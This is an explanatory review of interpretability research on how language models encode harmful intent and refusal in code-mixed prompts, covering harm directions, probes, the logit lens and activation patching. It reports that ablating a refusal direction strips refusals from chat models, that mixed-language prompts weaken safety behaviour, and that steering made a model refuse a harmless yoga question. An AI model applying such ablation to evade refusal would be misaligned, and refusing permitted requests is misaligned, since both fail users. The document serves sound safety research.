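# How language models represent harmful intent in mixed-language prompts

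## Mixed-language text and how a model's internal state is read

Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one conversation, and often in one sentence. For many bilingual people it is ordinary speech, and they type to chatbots the same way. A Hindi speaker who wants to know when the library opens could ask in at least four ways:

- English: What time does the library open tomorrow morning?
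- Hindi: कल सुबह पुस्तकालय कितने बजे खुलेगा?
- Hindi mixed with English, in Latin letters: Kal subah library kitne baje open hogi?
- English with one Hindi phrase: What time does the library open kal subah?

The two versions that combine languages are mixed-language prompts, which are single requests whose words come from two or more languages. "Kal subah library kitne baje open hogi?" has Hindi word order and ends with the Hindi verb *hogi* ("will be"), with the English words *library* and *open* placed according to Hindi grammar. Linguists call the language that supplies the grammar the matrix language, which is Hindi in this example. In "What time does the library open kal subah?" the matrix language is English, and the Hindi phrase *kal subah* ("tomorrow morning") is an insertion.

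*Kal subah* is also an example of transliteration, which means writing a language in another script by sound. Transliteration is separate from mixing, since a person can type a purely Hindi question in Latin letters, but the two tend to go together in some places. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi or Urdu often write those languages in Latin letters, mostly because it is easier to type, whereas people who mix English with Chinese, Japanese or Korean usually keep the original script. The survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reserves "code-switching" for changes of language between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within a clause, but adds that many researchers use the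 words interchangeably.

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Gupta and colleagues report that this safety behaviour gets worse in mixed-language text, but the reason is much less clear. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers the same request in mixed Hindi and English, it may have missed the meaning, understood the request without recognising the harm, or recognised the harm and answered anyway. Each failure would need a different fix, and the answer alone does not show which one occurred. The question is whether a model recognises harmful intent at a level of meaning that all its languages share, and at what point recognition fails to lead to refusal.

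Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the same point in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* about prompts written wholly in one language, where a model's responses look the same whether it fails to recognise harm or recognises it but fails to act on it. With mixed-language prompts, the model may also simply misunderstand the text. When Winata and colleagues tested eleven models on factual questions, performance was about 11% lower on average for mixed-language versions than for English ones.

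Much of the research concerns low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data, unlike high-resource languages such as English. Researchers don't agree on where to draw the line between them. Aziz and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They count languages above 1% as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource, which puts Polish in the high group and Hindi in between. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Polish among the mid- and low-resource languages.

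### From text to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed list that may be whole words, fragments or single characters. Common English words usually stay whole, but romanised Hindi words are often split. *Code-Mix Sentiment Analysis on Hinglish Tweets* (2026) gives the example of *likhna* ("to write"), which the tokenizer of an older multilingual model splits into *li*, *kh* and *na*. Romanised Hindi also has no fixed spelling, so *shukriya* and *shukria*, both "thank you", can become different sequences of tokens.

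The number of tokens needed to write text in a given script depends heavily on the tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) compared token counts for matched text across nine tokenizers. With the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model that appears in several of the refusal experiments, Hindi in its own script took 4.43 times as many tokens as the same sentences in English, at about one character per token. Romanised posts mixing Hindi and English took only 1.36 times as many as their English translations. The posts and the Hindi sentences came from different collections, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable. In a cleaner test that used identical Hindi strings in both scripts, romanising them cut the token count by 57% on Qwen2.5 but raised it by 23% on Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages.

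Changing the script of a text can greatly alter the number of tokens without changing the meaning, raising the count for some models and lowering it for others. Fewer tokens do not guarantee better understanding. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting messages by type, raises the possibility that a model's knowledge of Hindi is tied to native-script tokens. If so, romanised Hindi would be hard for the model to understand even when it takes few tokens.

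The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models that matter here. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer computes something from the current activations and adds the result:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + a_k + m_k$$

Here $h_k$ is the token's activation entering layer $k$, $a_k$ is the output of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and $m_k$ is the output of a second part that processes each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so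 it makes sense to look for a signal such as "this request is harmful" partway through the layers.

Researchers usually read the activation near the end of the prompt because these models process text from left to right, so only the last tokens can reflect the whole request. The exact token matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal slightly later, in the formatting tokens that follow it.

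### Tools for reading an activation

At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix $W$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer (leaving aside a rescaling):

$$p_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k)$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. In GPT-2, the middle layers' predictions were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", where the next word was "autoregressive", they included "enormous" and "massive". The lens is a natural way to check whether a model given Hindi passes through English words before it answers. But it shows only part of what an activation holds, as nostalgebraist warns in the post, and a model's judgement that a request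 is harmful may not correspond to any particular word.

For harm, the usual tool is a difference of means. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $N$ of harmless ones, average the activations of each, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_k(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_k(x)$$

The result, $r$, is a harm direction. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts and keeps the systematic differences between the two sets. Ideally, the sets differ systematically only in harm, but $r$ can also reflect differences in topic or phrasing because the harmful prompts often come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from general instruction collections.

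The harm score of a new prompt is the dot product of its activation with the harm direction, after scaling the direction to length 1:

$$s(x) = h_k(x) \cdot \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmless English prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 6). The harm direction is (4, 6) − (1, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request in English has the activation (4, 5) and scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The same request in mixed Hindi and English has the activation (2, 3) and scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The average harmless English prompt scores 2.2 and the average harmful one 7.2. The midpoint is 4.7, so the mixed-language request falls on the harmless side.

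Has the model lost the harm, then? Not necessarily. Mixed text might lower every score, harmful or not. AUC is a measure that ignores such a shift, because it looks only at the order of the scores:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s(x_H) > s(x_N)\big)$$

The AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt $x_H$ scores above a random harmless one $x_N$. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two harmful mixed-language prompts score 3.6 and 3.0, and two harmless ones score 3.2 and 1.4. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Yet all four scores fall below the English cutoff of 4.7, so using that cutoff would label all four prompts harmless. Low scores with a high AUC suggest that the signal is still present but too weak for the English cutoff. An AUC near 0.5 means that this direction no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

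A probe learns its own direction instead of taking a difference of averages. It is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, which researchers train on activations labelled harmful or harmless:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h_k(x) + b\big)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, train a probe on English prompts and apply it unchanged to prompts written wholly in other languages, to see whether the boundary between harmful and harmless carries over. Probes can score well by memorising particular words, a known weakness described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026). Researchers check for this with control tasks, which measure how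 well a probe learns random labels assigned to words. If a mixed-language prompt keeps the harmful word in English inside a Hindi sentence, an English-trained probe may be detecting the word rather than the intent.

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. If Hindi prompts gave a harm direction of (4, 3), its cosine with the English direction (3, 4) would be 24/25, or 0.96. If they gave (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0, and the internal state for a Hindi prompt could move far along the Hindi harm direction without changing its English harm score.

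### Why a readable signal need not be a used one

A high AUC shows that an outside observer can use the activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not that the model uses the same information to produce its response. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. In ablation, they remove a direction or component while the model runs. If refusals then disappear, refusal depended on what they removed. In steering, they add a direction. If the model starts to refuse harmless questions, adding that direction is enough to cause refusal.

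*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much those predictions depended on it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar split in a newer model, Gemma-2-9B, for a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. The study broke the probe's direction down into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions found by an automatic method that splits activations into a few, often interpretable, parts. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The study didn't test harm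 probes, but nothing in its method rules out the same split in them.

Evidence from interventions also has limits. Removing a direction can damage the model generally, and a garbled reply isn't evidence about refusal, so careful researchers check that the text stays coherent. Steering shows how a direction can affect the model when researchers manipulate it, but the direction may have less effect in an ordinary run.

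### Two names for one construction

The intervention work on refusal goes back mainly to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters with English prompts. At many points in each model, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They kept the difference direction that best controlled refusal while changing little else. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, and ablating this direction sharply reduced the refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for three health benefits of yoga, which a model declined with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

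Researchers still disagree about whether a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions whose combinations all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosines between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. All of these methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which restricts them to open models, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary systems.

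Arditi and colleagues caution that what they call the refusal direction might represent "harm" or "danger". The label describes what the direction does when someone adds or removes it, not what it means inside the model. Later researchers have not settled on one name. Oppong and colleagues subtract the mean activation of safe English prompts from that of unsafe ones and call the result the English refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues perform the same subtraction but call the result a harmfulness direction. Wang and colleagues also use the term "refusal direction", but they choose theirs as Arditi's group did, by how far refusals drop when they ablate it. A reader who relies on the names alone could easily mistake two measurements of the same thing for a disagreement, or the reverse.

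Below, "harm direction" means any direction computed by subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful prompts, whatever name the original paper uses. "Refusal direction" means any direction for which there is evidence that it tracks or controls whether the model refuses. The direction in Arditi and colleagues fits both definitions, as does the one in Aziz and colleagues, where ablating it reduced refusals. The direction in Oppong and colleagues is only a harm direction, because their analysis compares activations and does not test how the direction affects the model's replies.

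## Whether the middle layers work in English or in shared concepts

A harm direction computed from English prompts can work on a Hindi or mixed-language prompt only if the model represents the same meaning similarly in each language. Researchers have proposed two main accounts of how a model might do this. On the English-pivot account, the early layers in effect translate the text into English, the middle layers process it in English, and the last layers translate the result back. On the shared-concept account, the middle layers represent meanings in a form that isn't specific to any language.

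If the middle layers work in English, only the Hindi words in a sentence such as "Kal subah library kitne baje open hogi?" need translating, because *library* and *open* are already in English. If the layers work in shared concepts, the English words need the same kind of conversion as the Hindi ones.

### Llama-2's route through English

Much of the debate starts from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested Llama-2, an open model family trained on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In the translation task, a prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as *fleur* ("flower"), for the model to translate. The correct answer was 花. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and compared the probability of 花 with that of the English word *flower*, which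 appears nowhere in the prompt. In the word-completion task, the model had to supply a missing word from a short Chinese description, such as one of something often given as a gift and found in gardens.

The comparison works only if each token clearly belongs to one language, and many tokens don't. For example, *an* is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary and found 139 single-token Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens. Each pair gives separate probabilities for Chinese and English. When they repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, they dropped every word that starts with the same token as its English translation.

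In the translation runs on the 80-layer version of Llama-2, the lens spread its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary for the first 40 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, it favored the right meaning in English, with *flower* much more probable than 花. Chinese became more probable than English only in the last ten layers. The smaller versions showed the same pattern, as did the word-completion task.

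This looks like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues stop short of that conclusion. They also measured how much of an activation has any bearing on word scores:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean squared cosine between } h \text{ and the token vectors}}{\text{mean squared cosine among the token vectors themselves}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and the token vectors are the rows of the output matrix. A low $E$ means that much of the activation points in directions that hardly affect the score of any word. $E$ stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as the prediction switched to Chinese. So when the lens shows *flower*, the activation also holds much other information, such as the context and the language of the answer. The researchers conclude that the model's "internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", and that these concepts lie closer to English words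 because the model saw so much English in training.

The detour through English was weaker in a third task, in which the model only had to repeat a word, and for Chinese it nearly vanished. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suspect that a model relies more on the detour when a language has few whole-word tokens of its own, which would matter for romanised Hindi.

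### Whole sentences and a stronger claim

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main choices in an English-centred space. They had four open models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared before the model produced the word itself. For Mandarin, this happened with 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages.

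Inside the models, nouns and verbs first appeared in English far more often than grammar words did. When Llama-3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* ("water", "lake", "sun") first appeared in English, but *du* and *le* did not. The experiment covered only words that the models were about to write. If the same holds when a model reads, English would matter most for the words that carry the topic of a request, which are often the words that speakers insert into a mixed sentence.

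The researchers' other main evidence comes from steering. They used sentences in each language to build directions for topics such as animals, then used those directions to push the models to write about the topics. Directions built from English worked best, even when the output was in another language and a direction from that language was available. Schut and colleagues reason that if the models worked in a language-neutral space, the source language would make little difference. The result also fits another explanation, which is that the models are best at English, so English sentences yield a cleaner direction for a concept that all the languages share.

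### Models with a different main language

If the pivot comes from the training data, changing the data should change the pivot. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models on Japanese. Llama-2 had seen almost no Japanese, and its middle layers showed English. Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on text that is 90% Japanese, showed both languages. LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese, showed almost only Japanese when it completed or repeated Japanese words.

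LLM-jp also switched with the task, leaning towards Japanese when answering in Chinese and towards English when answering in French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its strong languages is closer to the output language, although Swallow didn't follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese.

In one small test, the pivot language seemed to affect the content as well. The test used questions whose answers differ between cultures, such as which month the school year starts. In the middle layers, the answers suited the culture of the pivot language, and in later layers they moved towards that of the output language. What the models treat as harmful could conceivably shift in the same way, but the test did not cover harm.

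Training a model on more languages makes English less dominant as the pivot language, but doesn't remove it. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025), the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 translated English words into Chinese. Its later middle layers gave English the highest probability, but they also gave noticeable probability to other languages, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language.

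Newer models also vary. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to three models as they began to reason about English science questions. It found mostly Japanese tokens in CAT-Thinking from the early layers onwards. Qwen-3 showed many Chinese tokens, then moved to English earlier than the others.

### Swapping activations between languages

The lens only observes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, intervened with activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and seeing what changes in the output. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. Another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers took the last token's activation at a single layer of the "book" run, put it in the same place in the "lemon" run,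 and let that run finish. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copy | What the "lemon" run produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying the last token's activation from an early layer has no effect, because it does not yet contain anything about this particular translation. In layers 12 to 16, the copied activation specifies Italian as the output language but not the word to translate, so the later layers still take "lemon" from the prompt that receives the copy. From layer 17, the activation specifies both. The model can therefore combine the concept from one prompt with the output language of another, and the last token represents the language before the concept. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of factual questions found the opposite.

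This experiment does not settle whether "book" has one internal form or a separate form for each language. If the form is shared, the activation for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ should split into two parts:

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

Averaging the activations for "book" over $k$ languages then leaves the concept untouched and blends only the language parts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

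Suppose a model represented each word with two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the language, with German "book" at (3, 2) and Spanish "book" at (3, −2). Their average, (3, 0), still clearly means "book" because the first number is unchanged. If the model instead stored "book" separately for each language, at (3, 0) and (0, 3), the average would be (1.5, 1.5), which might not correspond to any concept in the model.

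Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's activations for "book" over prompts with five input languages, including German, Russian and Chinese, and inserted the average where the French prompt had "lemon". The model produced "book" in Chinese with a higher probability than when they inserted an activation from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not raise the probability in this way, so the benefit came from mixing languages. The result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

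The result shows that languages share a representation, but that representation could still be English rather than neutral between languages. The average would have worked just as well if the model had turned every input word into English *book*.

### Sharing without an obvious pivot

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence on language neutrality because it compares models with different main languages. The researchers took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured the cosine similarity between the activations for each pair, minus the similarity between mismatched sentences. Translations were more similar to each other than mismatched sentences were, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of the mainly English Llama models, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language.

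The lens showed English words in Llama's middle layers for Chinese text, Chinese words in Baichuan-2's for English text, and mostly symbols with no clear meaning in BLOOM's. BLOOM therefore represents translations similarly without passing through any language that the lens can identify, which is evidence against the idea that a shared space needs English as a pivot.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the shared space affects the output. They subtracted Llama-3's activation for the English word "Bad" from its activation for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. This shifted the sentiment of the continuations about as much as using Spanish or Chinese words did, usually with little loss of fluency. A direction found in English can therefore have the intended effect on text in another language, which would also have to be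 true of a shared harm direction.

The most detailed evidence for a commercial model comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The method traces how features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, influence other features. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated a feature for largeness. Separate features represented the language of the prompt and led the model to answer in that language.

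Anthropic then changed these parts one at a time. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made it give the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. These interventions needed features several times stronger than in ordinary runs, so they are clearer evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

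English still had a privileged place in Haiku. The shared "large" features had stronger direct connections to the English output words, and other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. This is close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2.

Studies disagree about how scale affects the middle layers. Anthropic found that translations of the same paragraph activated more of the same features in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, report what looks like the reverse for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions written wholly in one language and used the lens to compare each answer in that language with its English version. The middle layers of the smaller models favoured English, while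 Gemma 2 27B favoured the prompt's language from layer 22.

The measurements may be compatible, because Anthropic counted features shared across languages, while Lim and colleagues measured which language's words an activation lies closest to. A large model could use the same features for a concept in every language and still carry a stronger trace of the prompt's language.

In many of their tests, Lim and colleagues found that languages which stayed further from English tended to have less accurate answers, and answers that agreed less with those in other languages. For the largest Qwen model, however, the link between distance from English and agreement disappeared on one of the three benchmarks.

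### What a lens can miss

The lens may also be biased towards English. Even if the middle layers represented a concept independently of any language, the lens would still output the nearest token, which would often be English in a model trained mainly on English.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that the apparent language of an activation depends partly on the lens used to read it. The study used a variant of the logit lens that researchers first fit to a sample of text. In Ministral-3-8B, versions fitted to English and to Chinese text gave different top words for the same activations on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Refitting on other texts in the same language changed the top words on only 1–10%. In a Qwen model, the English version produced Latin script and the Chinese version Chinese script on 39 of 80 prompts, though this split became less common with more fitting text.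 The plain logit lens needs no fitting, so it cannot have this exact problem. Even so, the English safety words that a lens finds in the middle layers of Sarvam-30B may partly reflect the lens.

### An English default that arrives before the content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to separate the language signal from the meaning. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a good translation of a different sentence. Any effect that the control also produces can't come from the original sentence's content.

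In Gemma-3-4B, copying activations at layer 16 turned most of the output into English, and activations from the wrong sentence did this just as well as those from the right one. At layer 17, the content of the copied sentence began to matter. This was clearest on a reading-comprehension test with four answer options, where copying from a run that had answered the same question correctly in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With activations from other questions, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing.

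The choice of a specific language other than English came several layers later. All three models that Qian and Scherrer tested showed the same order:

| Model | Layers | Default to English | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The plain logit lens results matched the patching results in Gemma. When the model translated English into Russian, Cyrillic letters had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the end. When it translated into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the probability of Latin script rose sharply from layer 16, and English grammar words reached 47% at layer 22 before falling. Other well-resourced languages in Latin script could also gain probability around layers 15 to 17, which may explain why Italian appeared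 so early in the "lemon" experiment.

These results count against a simple English pivot. If the model held the content in English, an activation from an unrelated sentence should not supply the English signal equally well. At the last token, English looks more like a provisional choice of output language, which the model makes separately from choosing what to say. But the patching covered only that token, so it can't show what form the meaning takes elsewhere in the prompt. It also can't show where the model computes the information, only when it becomes available at that token.

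Qian and Scherrer turned 76–97% of Gemma's outputs into English by copying whole activations. When they instead added or removed the sparse autoencoder features that seemed to represent the languages, the share of outputs in English stayed at its usual 0–5%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) did change the output language through a small set of features, but in the final layers. A search through features can therefore succeed at one depth and miss a signal that matters at another.

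### What this predicts for harmful requests

Suppose harmful intent behaves like "book", as a concept plus a language part. The harm score of a prompt, with $u$ as the harm direction scaled to length 1, then also has two parts:

$$s(x) = z_C \cdot u + z_\ell \cdot u$$

For prompts entirely in Hindi, the language part should be roughly constant, so it would shift every score about equally and hardly affect the AUC. In mixed-language prompts, the share and position of each language vary, and the language part may vary with them. That could change the order of some scores and lower the AUC somewhat, even if the model fully represented the intent.

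The model could also fail to form shared concepts. Its early layers have to assemble fragments such as *li*, *kh* and *na* into a word before any shared meaning can appear. If they don't, the harmful meaning never reaches the middle layers, so the AUC should fall towards 0.5 and the model should also misunderstand harmless questions in the same language mixture.

A strong harm signal would not guarantee a refusal. Later layers still determine the reply and its language, and the specific language is settled late. Evidence about this stage is also the most limited, because Qian and Scherrer used base models, which have had no chat training and so have not learned to refuse as chatbots do.

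Harmful intent may not behave like "book", because it belongs to a whole request, and the individual words can be harmless. Dumas and colleagues point out that they tested only very simple concepts. Nearly all the other inputs were also harmless, and most were in one language. Many of the translation prompts combined languages, but as lists of word pairs rather than sentences.

Trinley and colleagues came closest to testing naturally mixed text. They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with words from another language, and identified the 1,000 neurons in Aya-23 that best signalled each mixture. Two mixtures with the same base language shared more of these neurons on average (138 for French and 332 for Chinese) than two with different base languages (83). The base language therefore affected which neurons were selected more than the inserted language did.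 But a program swapped the words one by one, often ungrammatically, and the neurons distinguish mixed text from unmixed text, so the result is weak evidence about how the model represents the meaning of a naturally mixed question.

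## Where a mixed-language question lands among its single-language versions

Every mixed-language question has two natural reference points: the same question asked entirely in one of its languages, and entirely in the other. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured which of the two a mixed question resembles more inside a model. They used 955 harmless factual questions, ten open models, and nine languages paired with English. For each question they compared four versions, as in this English–Korean example:

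- English: Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?
- Korean: 누가 오만과 편견을 썼나요?
- English grammar with Korean words: Who wrote 오만과 편견?
- Korean grammar with English words: 누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?

The mixed versions come from the benchmark by Winata and colleagues, who instructed language models to mix two languages while keeping the grammar of one. Another language model translated the questions into the nine languages. This makes the versions easy to compare, but none is spontaneous bilingual writing.

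### Anchor bias

At each layer, Park and colleagues average the activations of all the tokens in a question. They take the cosine similarity between the mixed question and each single-language version, then subtract one from the other:

$$\mathrm{AB}_k = \cos(v_{\text{source}}, v_{\text{mixed}}) - \cos(v_{\text{target}}, v_{\text{mixed}})$$

Here $v$ is a question's average activation at layer $k$. The source language is English in the main experiments, and the target language is the one paired with it. The result is the anchor bias, which is positive when the mixed question is closer to its English version and negative when it is closer to its target-language version.

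Raw cosines are hard to compare across models because even unrelated questions have similar activations. Their average cosine was 0.79 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.98 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. A difference of 0.02 is therefore minor in the first model but covers nearly all the remaining range in the second. Park and colleagues rescale each similarity $s$ so that unrelated questions average 0 and identical ones score 1:

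$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - \mu_k}{1 - \mu_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average cosine similarity between unrelated questions at layer $k$. Subtracting one rescaled similarity from the other cancels the $\mu_k$ in the numerators, so normalising only divides the anchor bias by $1 - \mu_k$. The researchers then average the result over the upper half of the layers.

Suppose a model represents a question with two numbers, the first for its meaning and the second for its language. The English version is (3, 2), the Hindi version is (3, −2) and the mixed version is (3, −1). The mixed version has a cosine of 0.61 with the English one and 0.96 with the Hindi one, so the anchor bias is −0.35. If unrelated questions have an average cosine of 0.5, the normalised anchor bias is −0.35 / 0.5 = −0.70.

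The mixed version is much closer to the Hindi version, even though all three versions have the same first number, which represents meaning. Anchor bias can therefore be far from zero even when a model represents a question's meaning perfectly. A harm direction that depended only on the first number would give all three versions the same score.

### How far the mixed questions moved

The models had to answer in English, and Park and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The scores are low because the questions are hard.

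| Version of the question | Mean anchor bias | Mean answer score |
|---|---|---|
| English | – | 14.8 |
| Mixed, English grammar | +0.246 | 11.3 |
| Mixed, other language's grammar | −0.320 | 8.7 |
| Other language | – | 6.7 |

In all ten models, mixed questions leaned towards English when they had English grammar and away from it when they had the other language's grammar. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had an anchor bias of −1.011 with the other language's grammar. Without this model, the mean for the other language's grammar would be −0.243, about as far from zero as the mean for English grammar.

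The difference in anchor bias between the two kinds of grammar is more reliable than the sign of either value. When the researchers recalculated anchor bias in several other ways, the Llama models leaned away from English even with English grammar, but the version with English grammar was still closer to English than the other version.

The gap was small in the early layers and largest in the last 30% of layers. Qian and Scherrer found that models also settle on an output language in the late layers. If the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, much of anchor bias may reflect the language part of the activation rather than the concept.

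The shift also affects which parts of a model process a question. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. In three such models, the proportions in which the router used the sub-networks for a mixed question were closer to those for the single-language version with the same grammar. Across individual questions, this routing preference correlated with anchor bias at 0.703.

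### Vocabulary, grammar and script

The two mixed versions differ in more than grammar. On average, 59% of the tokens were English in the version with English grammar, compared with 40% in the other, so the gap could come from the number of English words. To check, Park and colleagues kept only questions with a more balanced share and recalculated the gap for each question:

| English share of tokens | Gap in Aya-Expanse-8B | Gap in Qwen3.5-9B |
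|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| 40–60% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 45–55% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The gap remains statistically clear in the narrowest band but is only about 30% of its original size. Grammar has its own effect, and the share of tokens seems to account for much of the rest of the gap.

A test on the Korean questions separated the effect of vocabulary from that of word order more directly. A language model put English questions into Korean word order, and Korean questions into English word order, without changing the words. On a scale where the ordinary English question is at +1 and the Korean one at −1, English words in Korean order averaged +0.647 across three models, and Korean words in English order averaged −0.876. Vocabulary determined the sign of the score, and word order changed only its size. The mixed questions fell in between, at +0.140 with English grammar and −0.625 with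 Korean grammar.

The effect also appears with source languages other than English. With Spanish as the source language, the mean gap across four models was 0.541, close to the 0.566 for English in the main experiment. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the gap was between 0.28 and 0.36 with Arabic, Hindi, Korean or Chinese as the source.

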